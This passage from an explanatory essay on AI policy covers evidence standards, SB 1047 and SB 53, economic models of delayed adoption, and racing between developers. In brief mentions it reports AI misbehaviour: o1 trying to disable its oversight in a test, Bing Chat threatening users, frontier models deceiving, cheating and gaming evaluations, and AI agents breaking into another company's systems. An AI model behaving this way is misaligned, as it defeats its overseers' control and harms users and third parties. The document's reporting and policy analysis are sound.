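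The Office of the Governor of California (2025) presented these recommendations as a framework for policymakers in California and beyond. That September Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener, which makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers. It omits SB 1047's ban on risky releases and its compulsory annual audits. According to an unofficial website on CalCompute, a public computing cluster that both bills proposed, the recommendations in Bommasani and Singer's report informed SB 53's final provisions. The overlap makes this plausible, but SB 1047 already included published protocols, incident reports and whistleblower protection. The experts may therefore have done more to make these ideas acceptable to the governor than to supply them.

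### What counts as credible evidence

The California report's three leaders and two lead writers joined 15 other researchers to make a more general case in the journal Science in July 2025. They note that fields differ in what they accept as evidence. Health policy mostly relies on randomised trials and observational data, while economic policy also accepts theory and forecasts. AI policy has no settled norm. Medicine has the GRADE system for rating how trustworthy a body of evidence is, but methods for certifying evidence about AI, or for combining conflicting studies, are at an early stage. The 20 researchers see the International AI Safety Report as a promising start because its writers select sources by their originality, impact and openness about methods and limitations, rather than relying on peer review alone.

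They also want evidence that policymakers can act on, so they recommend focusing on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with technology such as search engines. If a chatbot explains something about a pathogen that any library user could find, the marginal risk is close to zero, even if the answer looks alarming.

The 20 researchers do not specify how much evidence a given rule needs. Most of their article is about how policy can produce more of it:

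- Governments should encourage developers to evaluate models before release and to work with trusted outsiders. Developers and testers should disclose the conditions, including who paid and whether the testers were free to publish unfavourable results.
- Major developers should have to disclose their safety practices, to the public as well as to governments, because journalists, academics and ordinary citizens are often the first to notice harm.
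- Governments should monitor harm after release. No precise standards yet exist for who must report an incident, what counts as one and who has to know about it, but American rules on reporting cyberattacks offer a model.
- The law should shield outside researchers who act in good faith. To measure misuse they often have to get round a model's safeguards, which breaks the developer's terms of service and exposes them to bans or lawsuits.
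- Governments should strengthen defences that would help with or without AI. Controls on companies that sell biological materials, for example, would make weapons harder to build even if AI turned out to add little risk.
- Governments should help scientists reach a consensus, through bodies similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

A sceptic about extreme risks could accept nearly all of this, which is probably deliberate. The article also recommends "if-then" protocols, in which the parties agree in advance how they would respond to a particular finding. Someone who thinks dangerous capabilities will never arrive can sign the same protocol as someone who expects them next year, because the sceptic expects never to have to act on it. But they would still have to agree on a test that detects the capability, and a model that recognises tests might not trigger the response.

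### Biases in the available evidence

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that a high standard of evidence can prevent the evidence from ever appearing. Writing five months before the Science article, they criticised, among other work, a 2024 online article by 17 of the 20 researchers who wrote the Science article. The 17 had argued that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policy. Casper and colleagues complained that the online article's proposals were too vague to tell when governments had carried them out, and that it did not disclose the company affiliations of five of the 17. The version in Science largely addresses both complaints by including more specific mechanisms and a list of outside interests.

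Their main argument does not depend on this quarrel. They describe six biases in what researchers know about AI:

- Developers choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong.
- Some effects are easier to measure than others. Developers can train a model fairly easily not to insult a demographic group, but subtler prejudices survive in the associations it makes.
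- A record of safety says little about unprecedented failures. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times without disaster before it broke apart on its tenth launch.
- Researchers come from a narrow range of countries and backgrounds. Western work on fairness concentrates on race and gender and can overlook, for example, caste in India.
- The field's values favour performance. A review of 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019 found far more attention to how well systems worked than to users' rights or ethics.
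- Companies that regulation would affect carry out or pay for much of the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the 20 organisations with the most papers at a leading AI conference in 2023.

All six biases would lead people to underestimate harm. Casper and colleagues do not consider biases in the other direction, although some seem likely. Evaluators often build scenarios to provoke bad behaviour, and striking results attract attention. For instance, Bommasani and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o1 tried to disable its oversight 5% of the time, but only after the testers had indicated that it would be shut down for pursuing its goal. The test shows that this behaviour is possible, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use. So the evidence on AI is less reliable than it looks, but correcting it might not always make the risks look larger.

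### Rules that produce evidence

The paper usefully distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason, though not always a decisive one, to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these rules would improve that understanding.

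They propose 15 goals for evidence-seeking rules. Governments can set up an institute to study AI risks. They can require developers to register frontier models, describe the intended uses, assess the risks themselves and pay an independent body to assess them too. They can also require developers to document their plans for reducing risk, their monitoring after release, their security, their use of computing power and their procedures for shutting a model down. The public would see redacted versions of these documents, the authorities would see the full versions, and courts could compare a developer's documents with those of its peers. The remaining goals are labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers and incident reporting.

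Requiring companies to assess and record dangers is meant to change what they choose to know. At present, an engineer's email about a danger may become evidence in a lawsuit, and lawyers advise companies accordingly. Under the requirement, a company can no longer protect itself by keeping quiet. If courts and the public can read the records, the company has a reason to make sure they describe careful work.

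Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions against these goals in February 2025. Their ratings add up as follows:

| Jurisdiction | Goals met | Partly met or proposed | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Brazil | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Canada | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| United States | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 14 |

The totals are rough, and two of them are too generous. Casper and colleagues treat Brazil's AI bill as enacted when only the Senate had passed it, and all four of Canada's partial marks come from a bill that had lapsed the month before. The ratings also measure written rules rather than the evidence produced. Britain comes last, although its AI Security Institute is one of the few public bodies that test frontier models. Even so, most of these governments clearly could have asked for much more information.

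None of the seven let courts compare developers' safety documents. SB 1047 would have, by making it relevant in a lawsuit whether a developer's protocol was better or worse than its peers'. It also covered risk assessments, shutdown procedures, whistleblowers and incident reports. By demanding better evidence, Newsom therefore stopped a bill that would have produced a good deal of it. He could fairly reply that the bill tied these duties to a prohibition on release, which needs stronger justification, and that he later signed a law with many of the duties but not the prohibition.

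### Where the two papers disagree

By mid-2025 the two groups mostly agreed on process rules. Both want disclosure, outside scrutiny and incident reporting before the science is settled, and both warn that industries have used calls for evidence as an excuse for inaction.

They differ more over what to make compulsory. The 20 researchers would require disclosure but only "incentivise" evaluation before release, while Casper and colleagues would require risk assessments. They also differ over thresholds. The Science article warns against relying entirely on the amount of computation used in training to decide whom a rule covers. Casper and colleagues agree that it is a poor proxy for risk but think it may be the only workable one until agencies have the technical capacity to evaluate models well. They think a company wrongly covered by a registration rule would just have some unnecessary paperwork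 to do.

The disagreement over marginal risk is deeper. The 20 researchers use it to decide where to direct attention. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whom Casper and colleagues quote, argues that governments should not depart from existing rules until they understand the marginal risks of AI. That condition is hard to justify when outsiders can't measure those risks without new rules, which is often the case because developers control the necessary models and records. SB 1047 used the idea less restrictively. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which limited what the bill covered without delaying it.

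### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report has reworded its "evidence dilemma". The first edition, from January 2025, warned that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but that if action was delayed, a sudden leap in capabilities could make mitigation impossible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that early interventions could be harmful or become entrenched, and describes the risk of waiting more mildly, as vulnerability to serious harm.

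The change does not reflect weaker evidence of risk. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, said in an interview with Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026) that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". Early signs of deception and cheating had since appeared in some frontier models.

The dilemma is more severe for some risks than for others. Evidence of harm from AI-generated media is already strong, so a legislator who wants to act on fraudulent voice cloning has little reason to wait. The dilemma is most acute for risks that depend on future capabilities, where the evidence consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Waiting may not resolve it. Researchers need months or years to study how a model affects society, and by then developers have replaced it with a more capable one. Models have also become more likely to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so later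 test results could be less informative than earlier ones.

Developers have faced the same choice and have not insisted on proof. In 2025 several released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Doubt about safety is a much easier condition to meet than proof of danger. Legislators who demand proof of harm therefore require stronger evidence than some of the companies they would regulate did. This is partly justified, because a company can drop a safeguard in a day, while a legislature may need years to repeal a law.

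The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reached a similar view in July 2026. Its *Preliminary Report* says that governments depend on scientific evidence that may become clear only after the chance to act has passed. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the findings, saying that "the world cannot govern what it cannot understand". If he meant this literally, governments would have to wait for an understanding that, according to the panel, may come too late.

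### The tobacco and fossil-fuel comparison

Several studies in the early 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, and in 1954 an American Cancer Society study found a death rate 52% higher among smokers. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm, but in public they emphasised uncertainty and supported organisations that would call for more studies. "Doubt is our product", one executive explained. Federal regulation came in 1966 and required a single line on each packet saying that smoking may be hazardous. The companies had lobbied for this instead of stronger warnings. The regulation also prevented states from taking tougher action. Lawsuits eventually exposed what the companies had known, and in a 1998 settlement the four largest agreed to payments estimated at $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years.

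Oil companies behaved similarly. In 1968 a study for the American Petroleum Institute, their trade association, linked rising carbon dioxide to higher temperatures and melting ice caps. Exxon's researchers later projected global warming with what Bommasani and colleagues describe as 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

Casper and colleagues see the same "deny and delay" strategy in debates over acid rain and the ozone layer, and suspect that it is now being used in AI debates. They print three unattributed quotations that are hard to tell apart and invite readers to guess where each came from. One comes from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from a letter that Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress sent Newsom about SB 1047.

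But people also use the same words to ask for more evidence when the evidence really is poor. The warnings turned out to be right in all of the historical cases that Casper and colleagues chose, so their sample has no false alarms, such as the fear that passengers on early steam trains would run out of oxygen. The resemblance to past cases shows that a call for evidence can be a tactic, so it is worth asking who is making it and what they would accept as sufficient, but the resemblance cannot show whether a particular warning about AI is true.

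Some of the conditions that made the earlier deception possible do exist in AI. Developers know far more about their models than outsiders do, could lose money under strict rules, and publish little about how people use their products. Most of the people who might check their claims have also received money from them. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which the large majority of academic computer scientists examined had at some point worked for large technology companies or received funding from them.

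Unlike cigarette makers, who at a comparable stage were denying that their product caused disease, AI developers are themselves the source of much of the alarming evidence about AI. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. The science is also less settled. Independent researchers had already established the link between smoking and cancer when the industry began to dispute it, whereas independent experts still disagree about the most severe risks from AI, and developers may be nearly as uncertain as everyone else.

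The public doesn't know whether any developer is hiding evidence of serious harm. Neither Casper and colleagues nor Bommasani and colleagues give an example comparable to the tobacco files, and Bommasani and colleagues say they are not attributing the same motives to AI companies. The lack of an example is only slightly reassuring, because the tobacco files also stayed secret for decades. This uncertainty is a good reason to require disclosure and independent checks, which would be useful whether or not developers are honest, but not to assume the worst about their models.

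### The harm from acting too early

Governments that act on weak evidence can adopt harmful rules. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, argue in their book AI Snake Oil that estimates of the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI are not meaningful, because no past data exist to calibrate them. A government that restricted AI because of such estimates could lose real benefits, for example in medicine, to avoid a danger of unknown size. Newsom argued that a badly aimed law could also give the public a false sense of security. Expensive requirements tend to favour large companies, which can spread the cost over more customers. Bommasani and colleagues warn against protecting incumbents in this way.

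A mistaken rule can also be hard to remove, as could have happened with SB 1047. The bill let a state agency revise the computation threshold every year from 2027, but it also set a minimum training cost of $100 million that the agency could adjust only for inflation. Within months DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 model, which Bommasani and colleagues cite as a sign that developers need less computation for a given level of performance. As training costs fell, more and more capable models would have escaped the law, and only the legislature could have brought them back in. By then, developers below the limit would have had a strong interest in keeping it.

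Bommasani and colleagues use the history of the internet to argue for early action. Its designers built it for a small community that trusted one another, and the security weaknesses persisted after it became a commercial network. In 1988 a graduate student lost control of a program he had written to count the machines online, and within a day it compromised 5% to 10% of them. Because early choices last, they should include safety. But bad early rules persist as much as good ones, which is a danger for regulators.

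Casper and colleagues offer a partial answer, calling the burden of an over-inclusive registration rule "practically negligible" beside the societal risks of AI. This seems right for registration, since filling in a form takes little effort. It is less convincing for some of their other goals, such as independent risk assessments, because competent assessors are scarce and expensive. The comparison also assumes that AI's risks are large, which is part of what the two sides dispute. They are more convincing in answering the objection that information from process rules would lead to stricter regulation later. They reply that it would do so only by persuading policymakers, and that a democracy should not need protection from facts about the products it uses.

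Legislators can make early mistakes less harmful by planning to correct them. American pesticide law, which Bommasani and colleagues consider a success, allows conditional registration and emergency exemptions, and regulators re-evaluate products as the science develops. An AI law could similarly set a review date, or let an agency replace a failing measure as well as adjust its numerical value.

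This suggests that a rule should require more evidence the more burdensome it is and the harder it is to reverse. A duty to report incidents needs little more than a plausible concern, while a ban on releasing a model needs much stronger grounds. The principle is least helpful for burdensome restrictions meant to prevent irreversible harm. If legislators demand strong evidence for these, they may act after the harm is done, and if they accept weak evidence, they may give up large benefits without preventing any harm. To choose between these errors, they need to estimate how much harm each would do and how quickly they would learn more. Economists have tried to build these estimates into formal models of delay.

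## Economic models of waiting, limiting and learning

Economists began to model delay under uncertainty in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to preserve a natural area or develop it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that might destroy public forests. Both concluded that planners who replace every uncertain benefit with its average and compare the totals make irreversible choices too often when they could have learned something by waiting, even if they don't mind risk.

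### Option value

Suppose that a new technology yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 20% chance that it is harmful, in which case full adoption causes a loss of 80 that nobody can undo. Ignoring interest, the choices have these average values:

| Choice | Value |
|---|---|
| Adopt now | 20 − 0.2 × 80 = 4 |
| Wait one period, if waiting reveals the truth | 0.8 × 10 = 8 |
| Wait one period, if waiting reveals nothing | 0, since adopting then would be worth 10 − 16 = −6 |
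| Try it at a tenth of full scale, if only use reveals the truth | 1 − 1.6 + 8 = 7.4 |

Adopting now is better than never adopting, but waiting is worth twice as much if the truth comes out after one period. Waiting gives up the first period's benefit, but it lets society reject a harmful technology. If waiting reveals nothing, a planner faces the same gamble later with half the benefit, and should have adopted at once. The trial, with benefit and harm in proportion to its scale, is nearly as good as waiting for the truth. The benefit, the harm and the odds are the same in every row, so the right decision depends on how people learn.

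Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, defines option value as the difference between waiting when the planner will learn the truth and waiting when the planner won't:

option value = E[max(A, R)] − max(E[A], E[R])

A is the actual value of adopting in the second period, R is the actual value of refraining, and E is the probability-weighted average. In the first term the planner learns the truth before choosing, while in the second the planner must choose using only the averages. In the example, A is 10 if the technology is safe and −70 if it is harmful, and R is always 0. The first term is 8 and the second is 0, so the option value is 8.

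Option value is never negative, because a planner can always ignore the news. But that doesn't make waiting always best, a confusion that Fisher and Hanemann (1985) set out to correct in *Quasi-Option Value*. With the numbers above but a 5% chance of harm, the option value would still be 3.5, yet adopting now would be worth 16 and waiting for the truth only 9.5. Waiting to learn is better only if the chance of harm exceeds one in seven.

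Fisher points out that option value also disappears unless the planner learns something by waiting and is free to postpone the decision. Even then, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for caution fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits now for benefits later, though it holds more widely than economists generally recognise. Delay can also be worthwhile when nobody learns anything, for instance if the technology gets cheaper. The theory of business investment had combined this gain with the value of new information, and *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* separates the two.

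Fisher and Hanemann distinguished "independent" learning, which does not require development, from "dependent" learning, which does. Biologists can study the medicinal uses of rainforest plants without anyone clearing the forest, but an oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the California coast. Fisher and Hanemann thought independent learning was usually more relevant to environmental harm, but they called this an empirical question.

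How much can be learned about an AI system before its release depends on the effect being studied. A laboratory can test an unreleased model to see whether it helps people design a weapon, but the effect of chatbots on schooling will show up mainly in schools. Recent economic models of AI regulation differ largely in which of these situations they describe.

### When knowledge comes with time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply the case for waiting to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have harmful uses in many sectors, which they call a "disaster". If it does, some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. At first nobody knows whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. Acemoglu and Lensman assume people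 learn about this risk at the same rate however many sectors have adopted the new technology.

In their model, a planner who counts all the harm to society should let a sector adopt when

αQ_N − Q_O > µλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

where

- Q_O and Q_N are the quality of the old and new technologies, which grow at the yearly rates g_O and g_N;
- α measures how well the new technology suits the sector;
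- δ is the yearly damage it does in the sector after a disaster, per unit of Q_N;
- µ is the current probability that there will ever be a disaster, and λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if so;
- η is the probability that the sector cannot switch back;
- ρ is the yearly rate at which the planner discounts the future.

The left side is what the sector gains per year by using the new technology. The right side is the expected loss from getting stuck with it, which is the yearly chance that a disaster occurs and traps the sector, multiplied by the sum of the old technology's lost output and the lasting net damage. As years pass without a disaster, µ falls and the new technology's advantage over the old one grows, so more sectors meet the condition, starting with those where the new technology could do the least damage.

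In their illustration, the old technology improves by 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. The initial probability of a disaster is 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors using the new technology would be unable to abandon it, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

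Faster growth calls for slower adoption because the damage grows along with the technology's capabilities. At a discount rate of 4%, damage that grows by 2.6% a year forever has a present value of about 71 times its current yearly amount. At 3.8% growth, it is 500 times. A few years' delay loses relatively little of the benefit, since most of it lies far in the future. With these numbers, however, under the formula the first sectors adopt the faster-growing technology after about 9 years and the slower-growing one after about 18. The slower-growing technology is the more widely used of the two only from around year 22.

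The result depends on the assumption that damage grows forever and nobody learns to repair it. If every sector could switch back, η and the right side would both be zero, and each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better. Acemoglu and Lensman also concede that faster adoption may be best if regulation can prevent misuse, and that nobody can be confident of the right values for their parameters. The figures of 40 and 60 years therefore illustrate the argument but are not much use as a timetable.

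In this model, firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on each sector equal to the expected damage it does to others would correct this, but the government would need detailed knowledge of every sector. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a cruder rule, which they call a regulatory sandbox. Sectors with low potential damage may use the technology freely, and the rest must wait until a set date. They prove that some rule of this kind is better than no regulation, provided the government can tell which sectors are dangerous and keep the technology out of them.

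### When knowledge comes from use

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), Joshua Gans assumes that society learns about AI's harms by adopting it, rather than through the passage of time alone. In his two-period model, the chance of detecting harm in the first period equals the level of adoption in that period, measured as a share of full adoption. If AI is harmful and society adopts it at 30% of full scale, society has a 30% chance of detecting the harm in the first period.

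Suppose first that society can withdraw AI after the first period. Adopting it fully from the start is then worth

b − µd + β(1 − µ)b

where b is the benefit from one period of full adoption, d is the damage from one period if AI is harmful, µ is the probability that it is harmful, and β is the weight the planner gives to the second period. The first two terms are the gamble in the first period. The last is the benefit of continuing if AI proves safe. With b = 1, d = 4 and β = 0.9, full adoption is worthwhile as long as the chance of harm is below about 39%. A planner who expected to learn nothing would adopt only if it was below 25%.

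Gans compares learning from use with what he calls lab learning, which needs time but no adoption. His results are for first-period adoption, relative to a planner who cannot learn at all. An optimist here is a planner who would adopt AI even without learning more:

| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from use | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down, pessimists may speed up |
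| Lab learning | No change | Optimists slow down, pessimists do not change |

The case for delay is therefore strongest when laboratories can find the harm and adoption is hard to undo, while the case for speed is strongest when the harm shows up only in use and society can withdraw the technology afterwards.

A planner can easily overestimate how much a small trial would reveal. The trial worth 7.4 in the earlier example was certain to reveal the truth. If a trial at a tenth of full scale had only a one-in-ten chance of detecting harm, as Gans assumes, a clean result would lower the probability of harm only from 20% to about 18%. That is still too high to justify expanding, so the trial would be worth only about 0.4, and adopting now would be better. The trial would have to reach about 43% of full scale before a clean result justified expanding further. Fisher and Hanemann made the general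 point in 1985 that much depends on how much development it takes to produce the information.

Adoption can also be reversible when its harm is not, because withdrawing a chatbot stops further damage but does not undo what it has already done. Gans mainly considers job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, which a government can usually respond to after they appear. His argument for speed does not apply to a catastrophe that the first period of use might cause.

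The case for learning from use is more persuasive for harms that depend on how people adapt. Gans's example is education, where generative AI may make assessment harder and demotivate students at first, but also offers personalised teaching in the longer term. Laboratory tests would tend to detect the first effect and miss the second. Gans also finds that preparing to repair harm partly replaces learning from use, because a planner who can limit the damage has less need to discover it early. He would fund several AI designs at once, much as Collingridge advised, so that a regulator who discovers harm has an alternative to promote.

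### When the developer knows more than the regulator

Acemoglu and Lensman, like Gans, assume that everyone sees the same evidence. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) study a firm that learns privately as it develops a technology. The regulator does not know what the firm has found, what it might find later, or whether it can find anything. At any level of confidence, the firm also wants to go further than society does, perhaps because other people would bear part of the harm.

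Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule with the best guaranteed result, meaning the rule that does best if the firm's learning turns out in the worst possible way for society. Their answer is a fixed fee for taking part, no additional tax as development proceeds, and a hard quota that the firm may not exceed. The quota is the level of development l that maximises

[U(l) − U(0)] + V(l)

where U(l) is the firm's expected payoff from developing the technology to level l, V(l) is society's, and both rest on what everyone believed at the start. The fee equals what the firm would then expect to gain by developing up to the quota.

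Below the quota, the regulator does not change the firm's incentives. If the firm finds something bad enough to make it stop, society would also want it to stop, since society is more cautious than the firm. A tax that rose with development could make the firm stop to avoid the tax rather than because of what it found.

The quota addresses what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, when the firm is confident enough to continue but society, with the same information, would not be. Suppose that each unit of development brings the firm a gain of 1 if the technology is safe and a loss of 1 if it is harmful. Society's payoff is the same, except that a harmful technology causes it an additional loss of 0.01 times the square of the number of units. A firm that is 51% sure the technology is safe expects to gain 0.02 per unit and never wants to stop. Society would want it to stop at about 2 units,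 and at 100 units would expect to lose 47. Without a quota, society's expected loss can grow without limit. A tax at a constant rate per unit does not solve the problem, because the firm may become just optimistic enough to pay it.

The quota's drawback is that it also stops a firm with excellent evidence that its technology is safe. The regulator cannot distinguish such a firm from one that is only mildly optimistic, and firms have an incentive to exaggerate. If the regulator can learn too, Koh and Sanguanmoo find that the quota should change, but only in response to the regulator's own beliefs. On this account, a regulator that knows very little should still set a limit, and technical capacity lets it set a better one. This is a stronger reply to "understand first" than pointing out that delay is risky, because the reason for the limit is that the regulator knows less than the firm.

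Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that development is irreversible, since people do not forget how to build something. They also assume a penalty large enough that the firm never exceeds the quota. If the firm could treat the fine as a business expense, the fine would act as a tax, and the firm could exceed the quota whenever it was optimistic enough. Making firms liable for harm reduces the conflict of interest but does not remove it, because a bankrupt firm cannot pay for a catastrophe.

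### A cap that changes as people learn

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by doing with learning by waiting. In its model, a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology in each period and can never scale it back down. Larger scale and the passage of time both produce information, and the firm may see more of it than the regulator. Some side effects, for example, might appear only after many people have used a product for years.

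The regulator first works out what it would do if it ran the firm itself with only its own information. It looks for the plan that gives the largest expected value of

V(µ₁, ℓ₁) + βV(µ₂, ℓ₂) + β²V(µ₃, ℓ₃) + …

where ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on are the scale of the technology in each period, µ₁, µ₂ and so on are the probabilities that the technology is beneficial given what people know at the time, V is the payoff to society, and β is the weight on each period relative to the one before. The scale may never fall from one period to the next. The regulator then announces the planned scale as a maximum. The firm may do less without penalty but may not do more, and the maximum changes as the regulator learns.

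In the worked example, where a small trial reveals the truth, the cap would be a tenth of full scale in the first period. In the second period, it would rise to full scale if the trial went well and stay at a tenth if it didn't.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives society a better guarantee across all the ways a firm might learn. A firm that stays below the cap has received bad news or thinks it might, and its caution keeps society's options open too. They also show that this is the only such rule that a regulator would never later have reason to replace. This matters because companies that expect a regulator to change its mind will try to influence the change. The proof covers firms that take harm less seriously than society does, but not firms that would profit from the harm itself.

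The argument depends on irreversibility. If firms could scale a harmful technology back at no cost, learning by doing would be much less dangerous and there would be less reason to cap it. AI fits the assumption of irreversibility best where developers have published a model's weights.

The two economists apply their reasoning to the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause. They think it now looks premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and continued scaling had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Their formal results do not depend on this judgement. The economists leave open where the limits should be, who should decide and how to enforce them.

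### Rivals

None of the models so far includes a competitor. In the worked example, suppose that another country adopts the technology immediately and that its adoption alone would cause the full loss everywhere. Waiting then gives up a benefit of 10 without preventing any of the loss. Fisher's second condition, the freedom to postpone, no longer holds.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two rival firms would restrain themselves without government intervention. Each firm chooses how fast to develop, and earns more the further ahead it is. Safety research advances at a steady pace. Once the leading firm's capabilities exceed what that research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing cannot last, but the firms can sustain an arrangement in which both keep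 pace with safety research. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

The firms respond only to their own lost profits, so they may race at a level of risk the public would find unacceptable. Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can hide new capabilities for some time before release can build a larger lead by the time its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh write about companies but think the results might also apply to the United States and China, in which case each government would need to see what the other's developers were doing.

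Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantitatively models a race between three companies in the period between AI that automates software engineering and AI that surpasses human experts at everything. In the model, waiting is useful because safety research continues in the meantime and makes every later system less dangerous. A year of this research at the usual level of effort reduces the danger at each later stage by nearly two-thirds.

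Racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule bound all three and they chose it to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 4.1%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the strength of competition in the model to fit the racing speed. The more useful result is that impatience, and the fact that each company bears only part of the danger, explain less than a tenth of the companies' reluctance to accept one more month of delay. The rest comes from the fear of losing the market.

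If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow down only partway, so most of the gain requires a common rule. Safety audits with no limit on speed do not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from going faster. Publishing all capability research immediately would slow it, since nobody could get ahead, though Gan notes that actual releases are late and incomplete, and also reach foreign rivals.

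### What enforcement requires

Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), models a foreign rival as a limit on delay. If the leading country's developers stopped, the rival would need about a year to catch up, so no stage of development may arrive more than 12 months late. The regulator also wants to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe under a ceiling. By the end of the period, the risk without any safety research would be about 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve it almost six times. Gan's central assumption is that each halving takes 2.9 months with every chip devoted to safety, which adds up to just over 17 months. Developers have 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 of permitted delay. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both the risk ceiling and the deadline.

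Nobody has measured how productive safety research is. A regulator that promises both a maximum risk and a maximum delay is therefore relying on a guess, and if that guess is too optimistic, the regulator will have to break one of the promises. A rule that specifies how developers use their computing power avoids this problem but leaves the level of risk uncertain.

The rules also differ in what an inspector would have to observe:

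| Rule | What an inspector must observe |
|---|---|
| Pause, with all computing power serving customers | That no computing power trains or improves models |
| Pause on capability research, with safety research continuing | That capability research has stopped and the safety research is genuine |
| Minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research | How the company classifies its computing, and what safety research it publishes |
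| Only older models may assist AI research | Which model the researchers are using |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it |

The ceiling targets the danger most directly but is the hardest to check, because assessors would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. A complete pause is easier to verify, but in Gan's version it stops the safety research that would have made the delay worthwhile. Allowing that research to continue would require somebody to distinguish it from capability research, and companies have an incentive to mislabel their work.

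## Rules that make AI developers supply information

A government that wants to limit AI development, or just follow it, needs information that developers hold. California and the EU now require developers to supply some of it, and the US federal government has arranged to see the most capable models before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) broke into another company's systems, and officials had to find out what happened.

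### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 in 2025, after the governor had vetoed a stricter bill. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and review it every year. They must also publish a report on each new model when they release it. About every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from using their own models internally.

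Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office, but only 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The act as passed defines these incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. An incident in which a model uses deception to get around its developer's controls also counts, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

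Nobody outside the company has to check its reports. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the American and European rules as of January 2026. It notes that California receives summaries of risk rather than the underlying test data, cannot independently verify them, and keeps no register of the developers the act covers. Some duties depend on whether a company uses a model "extensively" internally, but the act does not define "extensively".

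Employees are the main safeguard against false or missing reports, since SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain whistleblowers. But late amendments narrowed the protected group, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The act protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. A programmer on another team who notices a danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report suspected law-breaking and may not help if the danger breaks no law.

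New York's RAISE Act is stricter in some ways. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and requires them to register, but it does not protect whistleblowers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* also lists Illinois among the states with laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### The EU's AI Act

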